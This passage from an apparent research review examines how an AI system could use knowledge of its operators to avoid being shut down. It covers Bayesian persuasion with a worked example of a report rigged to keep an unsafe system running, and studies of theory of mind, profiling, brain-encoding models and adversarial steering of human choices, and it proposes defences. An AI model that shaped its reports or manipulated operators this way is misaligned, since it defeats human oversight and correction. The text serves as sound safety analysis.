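An AI may also stay silent because it can predict the human's response. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), an AI that has seen a sign of danger the human hasn't seen can ask the human to step in. Asking carries a penalty, which *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes as the mental effort of dealing with the question. If the human thinks danger is unlikely and would let the AI proceed anyway, asking would incur the penalty without changing the outcome, so the AI doesn't ask.

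### Choosing what the operator learns

So far the AI has shared the human's goal. A misaligned AI has a different goal, and knowledge of the operator then gives it power. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out how much one side can gain just by controlling what the other side learns. The decision-maker in the model is Bayesian, meaning someone who revises their beliefs by the correct amount when they see new evidence. In the paper's example, a prosecutor chooses which investigations to carry out and must report the results honestly to a judge.

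The same numbers can be applied to the decision to switch off an AI system. Suppose an operator thinks a system is 30 per cent likely to be safe, and will keep it on only if that probability reaches 50 per cent. Without a report, the operator always switches it off. If a report always reveals whether the system is safe, the system stays on 30 per cent of the time.

The system can stay on more often with a less informative test. Suppose the test always passes a safe system and passes an unsafe one 3 times in 7. It then passes the system with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7, or 60 per cent. Half of those passes come from safe systems, so a pass raises the operator's confidence that the system is safe to 50 per cent, which is just enough to leave it on. The system therefore stays on 60 per cent of the time, even though the operator knows how the test works and reasons correctly.

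The only limit Bayesian reasoning sets is that the operator's beliefs after the report, averaged over the possible reports, must equal the belief before it. In the example, 60 per cent of reports leave the operator at 50 per cent and the rest at zero, for an average of 30 per cent. The system loses nothing when a report takes the operator to zero, because the operator would have switched it off without the report.

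The operator gains nothing from reading the reports. Without them, switching off every time is the right decision in 70 per cent of cases. An operator who reads them is also right in 70 per cent of cases, correctly keeping every safe system (30 per cent of all cases) and correctly stopping 4 in 7 of the unsafe ones (40 per cent of all cases).

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) examines how general this is. In its model, an AI knows the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. The human wants to guess them correctly, while the AI wants the human to guess "yes" as often as possible. If the answers are unrelated, the AI's best strategy leaves the human no better off than guessing without the AI. If they are related, information about one answer can help the human guess another, so the human's score may rise, but never by more than half. An operator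 might therefore learn more from questions with related answers than from a list of separate checks.

### What knowing the threshold is worth

The 3-in-7 test works because it fits this operator's threshold. Suppose the operator is actually a little more cautious and keeps a system on only when at least 60 per cent confident that it is safe. A pass still raises their confidence only to 50 per cent, so they always shut the system down. A test fitted to the new threshold would pass an unsafe system 2 times in 7. The system would pass this test half the time, and each pass would raise the operator's confidence to 60 per cent, so the system would stay on half the time.

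In general, the best test keeps the system on with a probability of 0.3 divided by the threshold. If the system overestimates the operator's caution, its chance of staying on falls slightly, but if it underestimates that caution, the chance falls to zero.

A system that cannot tell its operators apart can avoid risk by designing its test for the most cautious one. Suppose half of all operators have a threshold of 50 per cent and half have a threshold of 60 per cent. This test keeps the system on 50 per cent of the time, and knowing each operator's threshold raises that only to 55 per cent. If the thresholds are 50 and 90 per cent, the same knowledge raises it from 33 to 47 per cent. Knowledge of the individual therefore helps the system most when operators differ a lot, and a company could reduce this advantage by holding every operator to the same written standard.

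### Where the persuasion model fits badly

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender commits to a reporting rule in advance and cannot change or hide the result. They give examples where this is roughly true, such as medical trials that researchers must register before they begin. An agent that writes its own progress reports is not bound by such a rule. Even when it knows that it is unsafe, it would rather report a pass. A rational operator would expect that, ignore the reports, and switch it off. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that a sender who cannot commit never gains more than one who can, so the agent can achieve at most 60 per cent against this operator.

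The ceiling depends on the operator understanding the rule. If the operator wrongly believes that every pass is honest, an agent that always reports a pass stays on 100 per cent of the time. *Bayesian Persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2022) suggested applying the model to persuasive AI. One reader replied that the harder problem is getting an AI to tell the truth, which the model takes for granted. Another pointed out that a real AI might get the judge to do something other than update rationally. Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as using information to influence people who respond to it rationally, which leaves out flattery, fear and fatigue.

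Training might give language models a kind of commitment, because many learn partly from human ratings of their answers and so develop a fairly stable way of reporting that doesn't have to be agreed anew with each reader. *The Compliance Gap* (2026), a paper on AI systems that promise to follow instructions about how to do a task and then don't, treats their written answers as persuasion signals of this kind. Training favours text that people rate highly, which includes text that makes them believe the system has complied. Even an ideal reader can't recover information that the text doesn't contain. Human readers were poor at spotting the failures, while records of what the systems had done revealed them almost perfectly, so operators who read logs have an advantage over those who read summaries.

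The basic model also has only one receiver. Shutdown decisions often involve several people, and the outcome depends heavily on how their opinions are combined. Suppose two operators have thresholds of 50 and 60 per cent. If either can stop the system alone, it has to satisfy the more cautious one and stays on at most 50 per cent of the time. If both must agree to stop it and they read the same report, it can stay on 60 per cent of the time. But if it reports to each privately and they don't compare notes, it can send them misleading passes in different cases, so that at least one of them wants to keep it on 80 per cent of the time. Letting anyone stop the system, and showing everyone the same messages, would remove that advantage.

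Operators can also use more than one AI. Yachbes and Tardos describe work by Collina and colleagues on a human who consults several AI systems with different wrong goals. If some mixture of those goals is close to the human's, competition between the systems can serve the human about as well as one aligned system would. Systems that all had the goal of staying on would not meet that condition.

### Keeping the operator vigilant

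Obedience alone is not enough, because an obedient system can still influence whether anyone gives the order to shut down. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines a stronger property called shutdown instructability, which has three parts. The agent shuts down when asked. It ensures that the human is vigilant, meaning that the human asks for a shutdown whenever, on the information they have, letting the agent continue would be worse than stopping it. The agent is also cautious, meaning that people can always stop it without suffering for it. Without the last part, an agent could protect itself by becoming indispensable, and a vigilant human would then have good reason to leave it on.

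Carey and Everitt proved that an agent with all three properties does no harm on average. They also describe an agent that manipulates a person into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite of what the person said. This agent shuts down at the right times, but it would not obey someone who just wanted it to follow instructions.

Their definition is based on what the agent does, not what it intends, so it is easier to test than the 2015 rule against attempting to manipulate. Under this definition, whether an agent has the property also depends on the particular human and interaction. An agent that leaves one operator vigilant might not leave a more trusting one vigilant, so a test with expert staff would be weak evidence of how the agent would affect a tired contractor.

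The agent can still manipulate the human's mood, preferences or instructions about anything other than shutdown, provided it does enough good to make up for it. Carey and Everitt imagine an agent that cures cancer and also manipulates someone into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human would leave it running because it does more good than harm. But more computing power might make the agent harder to stop later, and their model covers only one shutdown decision.

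They write that a cautious agent which ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown by threats, deception or withholding information. This claim seems too strong for withholding information. Vigilance is defined relative to the information the human has, so the operator who reads the 3-in-7 test counts as vigilant. After a pass, continuing is no worse on average than stopping, so the operator has no duty to stop the system, even though a more informative test would have exposed many of the unsafe systems. A stricter definition would have to cover what the agent could have told the operator.

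Vigilance is also hard to check in practice, because engineers would need to know what is truly good for the human. If they knew that, they could build it into the system and would have much less need for instructions. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the operator or training the agent to explain the plan's consequences. They expect some existing methods to fall short, because their guarantee requires the human to be vigilant every time.

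### What a shutdown request can change

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) doubts that theory has shown the problem to be as hard as many researchers think. He restates it as designing agents that shut down on request in specified circumstances, do not try to prevent such requests, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. He focuses on cases where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He sets aside the broader ban on manipulation and deception, though an agent that talked its operator out of making a request would violate his second condition.

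Thorstad argues that the usual case for shutdown resistance leaves out important assumptions. Staying on may help an agent achieve one goal, but the agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and a catastrophe would ruin many of them. He makes a similar objection to a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that expects better results if its shutdown button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent the press. Thorstad points out that nobody in this set-up has yet asked the agent to stop. A request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and an agent that takes it seriously may come to prefer shutdown. He compares this to his dog, which drops something it wants to eat on a walk when told to.

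Thorstad also worries that some remedies make agents perform worse. Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to have no preference between running for a long time and running for a short time. Such an agent would presumably have little reason to persuade anyone to keep it on. But in one of Thorstad's examples, an agent can collect more coins by extending its run from two steps to five, and an agent trained this way does so only half the time, however many extra coins it could collect. He thinks developers should find out how likely shutdown resistance is before they accept such losses in performance.

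Thorstad is right that Thornley's theorem doesn't establish the danger by itself. But his reply relies on the same reasoning as the off-switch game and has the same weak points. It works only if the agent is uncertain and regards the operator as a reliable judge. Carey's faulty system would have treated the shutdown request as a mistake. Thorstad answers that anyone who expects such confusion to persist after an emphatic warning of catastrophe has to argue for it, but neither model shows whether it would persist.

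His reply also works only if somebody asks the system to stop. In the persuasion example, the operator reads a passing result, concludes that the system is just safe enough, and never asks. The system's own reports have removed the operator's reason to warn it, so it has no warning to learn from.

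## What language models can infer and predict about people

A system that knows how cautious its operator is can tailor its reports to that operator, as the persuasion model showed. Real operators don't publish how cautious they are, so a language model would have to infer this from what they write and do, predict how they will react to a message, and choose the message accordingly. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately, and a model can be very good at one and poor at another.

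### Working out what a character believes

Psychologists often test theory of mind in young children with a false-belief task. In one version, Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally thinks the marble is still there.

In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved 93 per cent of false-belief tasks, about as many as a nine-year-old, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026). In the version he published in 2024, a model got credit for a task only if it also correctly answered questions about matched stories in which the character's belief was true. Because this made the test harder, the newer GPT-4 did only about as well as six-year-olds.

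The psychologist Tomer Ullman argued in 2023 that small changes to the wording of false-belief tasks made language models fail them. In one classic task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person should see the popcorn. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 passed many of the original tasks but did not account for how changes like this one altered what the character believed.

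Later models still have this problem to some extent. One group generated stories in which characters come and go, talk and move things, and searched for the ones hardest for models. GPT-4o got 9 per cent of those right. This is not a typical score, because the group selected the stories for difficulty. Adults also sometimes fail altered versions of the tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the leading models as matching people on many of these tests but being brittle when someone makes simple changes to the tasks.

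One way to avoid the argument is to examine how a model gets its answer. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) did this in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, mainly with the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They gave it three kinds of puzzle with the same structure. In the belief puzzles, a character misses a change. In the photograph puzzles, the scene changes after someone photographs it. In the code puzzles, a short program copies a list and then alters the original. The researchers swapped the outputs of individual attention heads (components that carry information from one word to another) between versions of a puzzle, and recorded which swaps moved the model towards a different answer.

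Mostly the same heads responded to outdated information in all three kinds of puzzle. The patterns of effects for beliefs and code had a correlation of about 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the researchers added the "out of date" signal from the photograph puzzles to the belief puzzles, it shifted the answers slightly more than the belief puzzles' own signal did. Transfer to code was much weaker, and the model may also have some mechanisms specific to beliefs. But it seems to solve Sally's problem largely with a general mechanism for detecting that a record no longer matches the world. This is a problem for efforts to filter knowledge of people out of training data, because a model might learn a good part of the mechanism from computer code.

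An agent trying to influence an operator would need to keep track of what the operator has and has not seen and act on it, not just answer questions like those in the Sally-Anne test. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with a word game. Two players each get a profession and the same list of four words, and they must pick the same word without communicating. For a doctor and a carpenter, the words might be "stethoscope", "saw", "table" and "time".

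When both players know both professions, "table" is the sensible choice because it loosely fits both. If only the doctor knows the other's profession, the doctor should choose "saw", since the carpenter has no reason to choose anything else. If neither knows the other's profession, both should choose "time", which has nothing to do with either job.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly almost every time in the first two situations. When one player knew more than the other, most of the other 13 models chose correctly only about 20 to 30 per cent of the time. When the better-informed player chose wrongly, it usually picked its own word or the shared one, as if its partner had the same information. When neither player knew anything, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. Most of the models were small, with 31 billion parameters or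 fewer, so the results are better evidence about the difference between small and leading models than about language models in general.

### Inferring what someone is hiding

The characters in these tests hide nothing from the reader, but an operator may be hiding a suspicion or a plan to stop the system that evening. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used a guessing game to test inference about hidden information, and reports the results in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). The study covered 5,060 conversations and 35 models. Humans guessed correctly 53 per cent of the time and the best general-purpose model about 57 per cent. An open model trained specially for the game reached up to 74 per cent.

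The best general model's four-point lead is small and would give an AI system little that an attentive colleague lacks. The trained model's result is more worrying because it suggests that the conversations contained clues that both people and general models missed. But training a model to find such clues normally requires many examples with known answers. A company's records of what its operators wrote and then did might supply those examples, if someone used them for training.

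The persuasion example gives some idea of how much accuracy at these levels could help a system stay on. When half of the operators had a threshold of 50 per cent and half had one of 90 per cent, knowing each operator's threshold raised the system's chance of staying on from 33 to 47 per cent.

Suppose the system can only guess which kind of operator it faces, and is right with probability q. When it guesses that the operator is the less cautious kind, it can use the report designed for a 50 per cent threshold. That report keeps it on with probability 0.6 × q, which is better than 33 per cent only if q is above about 56 per cent. If the system guessed as well as the humans in AISI's game, guessing would not help it. At 57 per cent accuracy it would gain half a percentage point overall, and at 74 per cent it would stay on about 39 per cent of the time. These accuracy rates come from a different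 task, so the example is only a rough guide, but it shows that weak inference about individuals can give a system almost no advantage.

People also reveal themselves through their choices. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and models play two games against computer programs. In one, the player is an employee who decides each round whether to work or shirk, and the program is an employer who decides whether to inspect. Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 did about as well as the human players. Three older models did much worse, but GPT-4.1 did about as well as people when prompted to predict the employer's choice before making its own. A model may therefore have a social skill that it uses only when prompted, and a test without the right prompt would miss it.

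The other game was a version of rock-paper-scissors with three opponents, ranging from one that did not try to predict the player to one that reasoned about what the player expected it to do. People did slightly worse as their opponents became more sophisticated, while GPT-5 did better and beat the human average against all three. The comparison somewhat favored the model, because people had three seconds to choose and the model had the history of the game written out in its prompt. But an AI system reading an operator's message history would have the same advantage. The bigger difference from real life is that each opponent followed one rule for 40 rounds, which operators rarely do.

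### Predicting an average person

Language models are good at predicting what groups of people will do. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar et al., 2024) used GPT-4 to simulate how people would respond to each version of the survey in 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. The correlation between the simulated and real effects was 0.85. It was no lower for studies that were still unpublished when the model's training data ended, so the model was not simply remembering the results.

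A system with this ability could estimate which of two warnings more engineers would ignore, without having interacted with any of them. That might be enough to delay a shutdown if the system has many operators and the delay requires only some of them to hesitate.

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., *Nature*, 2025) describes Centaur, a language model designed to predict individual choices across experimental psychology. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on written transcripts of 160 experiments in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people whose data was not used in training better than psychologists' specialised models did.

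Critics of Centaur mostly object to calling it a model of human cognition. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a memory test, whereas people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University replaced the task instructions with an instruction to always give the same letter. A person would have complied, but Centaur still tended to predict what the original participants had chosen. The model may have learned patterns in the sequences of answers without understanding the tasks.

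These are good objections to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but the shutdown argument depends only on whether a model's predictions are useful. The objections still matter because a model that relies on patterns from laboratory tasks may fail in unfamiliar situations, and a shutdown decision during a real emergency is probably one. Centaur is also given a person's earlier choices in the same experiment when it predicts their next one. An AI system would need a comparable record of an operator's past decisions, and most operators have seldom, if ever, had to shut down a dangerous system.

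### Predicting one particular operator

A model can predict people's behaviour with high accuracy without any information about how individuals differ. Suppose 90 per cent of a company's engineers pause an agent after a loud alarm and 10 per cent pause it after a faint one. A model that always predicts a pause for the loud alarm and no pause for the faint one will be right 90 per cent of the time, but it will be wrong about every engineer who responds differently from the majority. An agent trying to avoid shutdown would most need to identify the engineers who pause it after a faint alarm.

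*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), by Park and colleagues, tested how well a language model could simulate particular individuals. An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours. The researchers then gave each transcript to the model and had it answer a long social survey as that person would. The simulations matched about 69 per cent of the real answers. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched only about 81 per cent of their own earlier answers. The study's headline figure of 85 per cent is the first number divided by the second.

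Simulations given only basic facts such as age, sex and politics reached 71 per cent on the same scale. Much of the accuracy therefore came from what the model had already learned about similar people, and a two-hour interview about each person's life added 14 points. Those points may matter a lot to someone trying to influence one person, but few operators will give such an interview.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) used a stricter measure. A digital twin is a language model that is given detailed information about a real person and answers new questions on that person's behalf. For each question, the study tested whether people who scored higher had twins that also scored higher. A model that gives everyone the average answer gets no credit on this measure. Simulations with simpler descriptions of each person had a correlation of 0.145 with the real answers. The twins did better,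 but their correlation was still modest, and the paper compares it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

An earlier study of digital twins reported a much higher correlation, but it compared a person's answers across many questions. A twin can score well on that measure by predicting preferences that nearly everyone shares, such as preferring holidays to tax returns. The stricter measure is more relevant to shutdown decisions whenever operators differ in caution. If a company has trained them all to follow the same procedure, knowing how the average operator behaves may be nearly as useful as knowing the individual.

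### Turning a prediction into a plan

An agent could predict an operator's reactions well and still fail to work out what to ask first or what to leave out. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) introduced a game called MindGames that tests whether models can make these choices. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025.

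The persuader in the game wants the target to choose proposal A out of three. The target has incomplete information and starts out preferring, say, C. If the target learns everything, it will choose B. It will choose A only if it learns two particular facts and not certain others. The persuader therefore has to decide which facts to reveal and which to withhold, based on what the target knows and wants. The persuader can see what the target knows and wants in half of the games, and has to ask in the rest.

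The first target was a program that answered questions truthfully, gave no information unless asked, and changed its choice only when the facts justified it. Later targets were people, who either played a role with assigned values or used their own values to choose. The table shows the share of games in which the target finally chose the persuader's proposal.

| Target | o3, target's mind hidden | Human persuaders, hidden | o3, target's mind revealed | Human persuaders, revealed |
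|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| Person with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 was excellent when it was shown the program's mental state and no better than chance when it had to find it out. It asked fewer questions than the human persuaders and disclosed about twice as many facts, some of which must have pushed the program towards the wrong proposal. The earlier study had found the same weakness in o1-preview. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 associates certain beliefs with certain behaviour but lacks a working model of how one causes the other, although they note that poor multi-step planning or a target that said too little could also explain the result.

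The weakness hardly mattered when the targets were people. In games where people were assigned values and o3 was not told what was in their minds, it asked a question less than half the time and still succeeded in about half of the games. People volunteered what they wanted, and they were more willing than the program to choose an option that suited both sides. They almost never made a worse choice than the program would have made from the same information. The 94 per cent figure could easily be too high, because it comes from only 18 games and the researchers excluded more than half of the games in that experiment.

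This result weakens the argument's first step but in a way strengthens its conclusion. If o3 can persuade people without finding out what they think, a model can influence people even when it understands them poorly. The scores o3 got when it was told what the target thought suggest that a better understanding could still add a lot when the model is given this information.

An agent can also influence beliefs without saying anything. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 600 tasks, in settings such as a hospital and a military base. The models moved objects and sent characters in and out of rooms to give each character a certain belief. For example, to make Liam wrong about where the coffee machine is, a model could let him see it in the kitchen, send him out, and then move it. Harder tasks involved what one character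 believed about another's beliefs.

GPT-5 completed about 80 per cent of the tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, though its results varied more across settings than theirs did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much worse at creating false beliefs than at answering questions about the same situations. GPT-5 showed no clear difference between the two, so the gap between understanding a belief and planning to produce it may be narrowing in newer models.

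Every model was better at creating true beliefs than false ones, as people were. Slater and colleagues call this a positive sign for alignment, but it may only mean that false beliefs are harder to create, because the model has to keep the character from seeing something. The characters were also unusually easy to fool because they went where the model sent them and never became suspicious, whereas a real operator can check the logs.

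### Looking the operator up

A model that is bad at asking questions may find some of the answers elsewhere. For *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes a dossier on a person from sources anyone can search online. AI agents did as well as professional investigators, at one-eighteenth of the cost, on questions about the family, relationships and location of consenting participants. Volunteers rated the dossiers about themselves highly accurate, and their median estimate of the time a person would have needed to do the same work was 30 hours.

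Some of the agent's methods went well beyond a web search. It worked out one home address from the name of a family's email domain and inferred time zones from when people saved changes to software projects. Occasionally it found evidence of an affair. Engineers who operate AI systems often leave similar information behind, and an agent could use it to estimate when they are asleep or what they would least like their colleagues to know.

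A dossier like this contains facts about a person's life, so it only partly resembles what o3 had in the revealed condition of MindGames, which was a list of exactly what its target knew and wanted at that moment. If the target were an operator deciding whether to stop an agent, the closest equivalent to that list would be the team's recent messages and incident notes. An agent working inside the company may already have permission to read those.

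## What AI models of the brain and body add

An operator's messages and incident notes contain only what people chose to write down. Measurements of the brain or body might reveal what they left out, such as fear or exhaustion. Such measurements might also help an AI system find sights or sounds that affect people without giving them a reason they could examine. Researchers have made some progress on both uses, mostly with volunteers who lie in a scanner or wear electrodes.

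### Designing a stimulus for the brain

The main tool is an encoding model, a program that predicts how a brain will respond to a picture, sound or sentence. Researchers first record brain activity while people or animals take in many stimuli, then train a network to predict the recordings. To create a new stimulus, they start with an ordinary image and change it slightly so that the predicted response rises, repeating this hundreds of times. They then test the result on living subjects, because the predicted rise may come from an error in the model.

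In 2019, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo published an early demonstration with synthetic images and visual neurons. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *MindPilot* that such work typically needs electrodes inside the brain and targets low-level activity rather than states of mind.

Greta Tuckute and colleagues applied the method to sentences in 2024. They used an encoding model, built on a GPT language model, to choose sentences predicted to increase or suppress activity in the language network, the brain areas that process language. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review, reports that the sentences had the predicted effects in new participants. The effect depended mainly on how surprising and how well formed a sentence was. Neither property has much to do with whether a sentence is convincing, so an odd sentence can presumably increase activity in the language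 network without changing the reader's mind.

A model that matches the brain more closely does not always predict behaviour better. In *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that larger models match brain recordings more closely. But the review cites evidence that larger models are worse at predicting people's reading times from their estimates of how surprising each word is.

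### Meta's model of the whole brain

Meta has built a much more general encoding model. Its first version, described in *TRIBE* (2025), beat entries from 262 other teams in a 2025 contest to predict brain responses to films. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) introduced TRIBE v2, which predicts activity across the whole brain from video, sound and text. The researchers used more than 1,000 hours of functional MRI scans, which track brain activity through blood flow. The main training data came from only 25 people, and the researchers used scans of 695 others to test how well the model worked on new people.

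On the test data with the clearest scans, TRIBE v2's predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group's average response, about twice that of a typical participant's own scan. The model can therefore predict the average person's response without new scans, much as language models can predict the average result of a survey experiment. Fine-tuning on at most an hour of one person's scans improved the predictions for that person, and accuracy was still rising as the researchers added training data.

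Meta has published the code and trained model for TRIBE v2, so an agent with internet access could in principle use it to score draft messages by the brain activity it predicts they would cause. The score would probably be of little use to the agent. TRIBE v2 correctly predicts some of the regions that respond more to descriptions of emotional pain than to descriptions of physical pain. But d'Ascoli and colleagues say that it treats the brain as a passive observer and does not model how the brain produces behaviour. It might therefore predict that a warning will upset an operator, but not whether the operator will then shut the agent down.

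### Images aimed at the amygdala

A more worrying target is the amygdala, a brain region important in emotion and in disorders such as anxiety. In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) took 65 photographs predicted to have almost no effect on its activity and altered each one to make a version designed to raise activity and another designed to lower it. They used encoding models built from scans of eight people who had each viewed thousands of pictures. Six new people then viewed the altered images in a scanner.

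The images designed to raise amygdala activity did so compared with the neutral photographs, but they did no better than the most promising ordinary photographs from a collection of 72,000. Most of them showed faces with strong expressions, including broad smiles with visible teeth, and advertisers have long used smiling faces without brain scans.

The images designed to lower activity mostly showed buildings and vehicles, and their effect was smaller and not statistically significant. This weaker result matters because a system trying to avoid shutdown would often do better with a calm operator than a frightened one. The experiment measured only brain activity, so it gives no evidence that the images changed anyone's choices.

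Chen and colleagues suggest that models trained on much more data from one person might control that person's responses more reliably. Collecting that data would require long periods in a scanner, and few operators who supervise an AI system will agree to that.

### Reading a person's state

Electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, is cheaper and more portable than a scanner. Li and colleagues had ten participants memorise a target picture and then look at a series of generated images. A system used their EEG to choose what to generate next, and over ten rounds the participants rated the images as increasingly similar to the target. The signal was often poor, and the researchers dropped four of the ten participants from part of the analysis.

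The researchers also tried to improve participants' moods, but here the system used the participants' own ratings instead of EEG. On a scale from 0 (sad) to 1 (happy), the average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60 over ten rounds. A chatbot can get the same kind of feedback by asking how someone feels.

An operator's voice on a call, face on a webcam or pulse on a smartwatch might also show signs of stress or fatigue, but these signs are ambiguous. A fast pulse could come from fear, excitement or climbing stairs, and people frown when they are concentrating as well as when they are angry. A system would also need access to the microphone, camera or watch. It could often make a fair guess without them, since an engineer who has been answering alerts since midnight is probably tired.

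### Pictures that mislead people

Someone can make an image-recognition program classify a picture of a cat as a dog by changing the picture very slightly in just the right way. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial image, and for years they assumed that such changes didn't affect people.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested that assumption on 38 people. They blurred pictures roughly as the eye does, then designed changes that fooled ten recognition programs at once. Each picture appeared for about a fifteenth of a second. Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 29 were less accurate on the altered pictures than on the originals. Some of this drop could have occurred because the altered pictures were messier, so the researchers also added the same changes upside down. Twenty-two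 of the 35 did worse when the changes were the right way up than when they were upside down. With unlimited time, people generally saw the correct animal.

Later work found a small effect without the time limit. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments with almost 400 people in each. Participants looked at two slightly different versions of the same picture for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. They chose the version that the researchers had altered in that direction more often than chance, by 3 to 7 percentage points.

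In many of these trials the picture showed no cat, and participants had to choose between two versions that looked nearly the same. This design is good for detecting a very weak influence. An operator reading a dashboard has a much clearer signal, so a tiny change to the pixels is unlikely to make a red warning look green.

The effect probably arises because people and programs respond to some of the same features in pictures. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people strange patterns that a program had classified as familiar objects. When people guessed which of two labels the program had assigned, they were right 74 per cent of the time. Critics replied that the agreement was weak and depended on the choice of pictures and answers. The program had classified one pattern, an orange curve, as a volcano. *What do adversarial images tell us about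 human vision?* made the test harder by also offering "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which fit the curve about as well.

### Training a program to steer choices

Modelling people's choices directly, without modelling the brain, may be more effective. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan did this in two stages in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020). They first trained a small network to predict people's next move in a simple game, using records of people playing it. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer that network towards a chosen target. This training required far more play than people could provide, so they used the adversary with real players only at the end.

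In one game, players repeatedly chose between two squares and sometimes won a cent. The adversary placed the rewards to steer players towards a target square, but it had to assign exactly 25 to each square. It tended to put rewards on the other square when it predicted that the player would choose the target, so players rarely saw them. The 157 players chose the target 70 per cent of the time.

Information about how people learn made the adversary much more effective. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary on human data and another against a standard learning algorithm, then tested both on their simulation of people. The simulated players chose the target 76 per cent of the time with the first adversary and 58 per cent with the second. This supports the second of the five steps, that knowledge gives influence, at least when the system controls everything the person sees.

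A second game more closely resembles the work of an operator who approves hundreds of routine requests and must refuse the occasional dangerous one. Players had to press a key when a common symbol appeared and hold back when a rare one did, about one time in ten. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols and had no information about the individual player. Players made an average of 11.7 mistakes in 350 trials when the adversary chose the order, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. An agent that chose when to send the dangerous requests might cause an operator to make a few more mistakes without writing anything false.

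The third game was about trust. In each of ten rounds, players could hand over some money, which the researchers tripled, and the adversary decided how much to give back. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible was generous at first, then gave back less, and kept everything in the last round. It earned significantly more than one trained to divide the money fairly. Using a model of how people had responded to earlier repayments, the first adversary learned to build up trust and then exploit it, without anyone programming it to do so.

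### Changing an AI system's explanation

No one in these experiments had to decide whether to stop an AI system. The nearest equivalent is Li and Yin's 2024 study, *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, in which participants used an AI adviser for tasks such as judging whether a defendant would reoffend. The adviser made a recommendation and showed how much each fact about the case had contributed to it.

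Li and Yin trained a small network to predict how people would decide after seeing the recommendation and explanation. They used data from 42 to 80 people for each of four tasks, and the network's accuracy ranged from 65 to 79 per cent. They then altered the explanations to push new participants towards biased decisions, such as predicting that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. They kept the recommendation the same, and the altered explanation still had to support it.

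In three of the four tasks, the altered explanations made people's decisions significantly less fair on one of two measures. Participants rated the altered explanations about as transparent and useful as ordinary ones. When Li and Yin used the same method to help people decide correctly, accuracy improved in three of the four tasks.

Staff working under OpenAI's 30-minute rule might wrongly dismiss alarms about dangerous-looking agents more often if a person or an AI system similarly altered the monitoring system's explanations to emphasise the most innocent-looking evidence. However, the study's participants were online workers who each made 15 quick judgements for a small payment, and experienced engineers may be harder to mislead.

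The small amount of data used is less reassuring. Eighty people making 15 decisions each produce only 1,200 decisions, and a large company's records of which alerts its staff acted on or dismissed could easily contain more. Those records are also much more relevant to a shutdown decision than a brain scan is. Li and Yin recommend securing data on how people respond to AI advice. For an AI developer, that would include denying its agents access to records of what operators approved and refused.

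## What makes language models persuasive in experiments

The program that steered people's choices in simple games controlled everything the players saw, whereas an agent trying to avoid being shut down would usually have to rely on words. In very large experiments on conversations between people and language models, information about the particular person has usually added little to the model's persuasiveness. How much the model says seems to matter more.

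### How a persuasion experiment works

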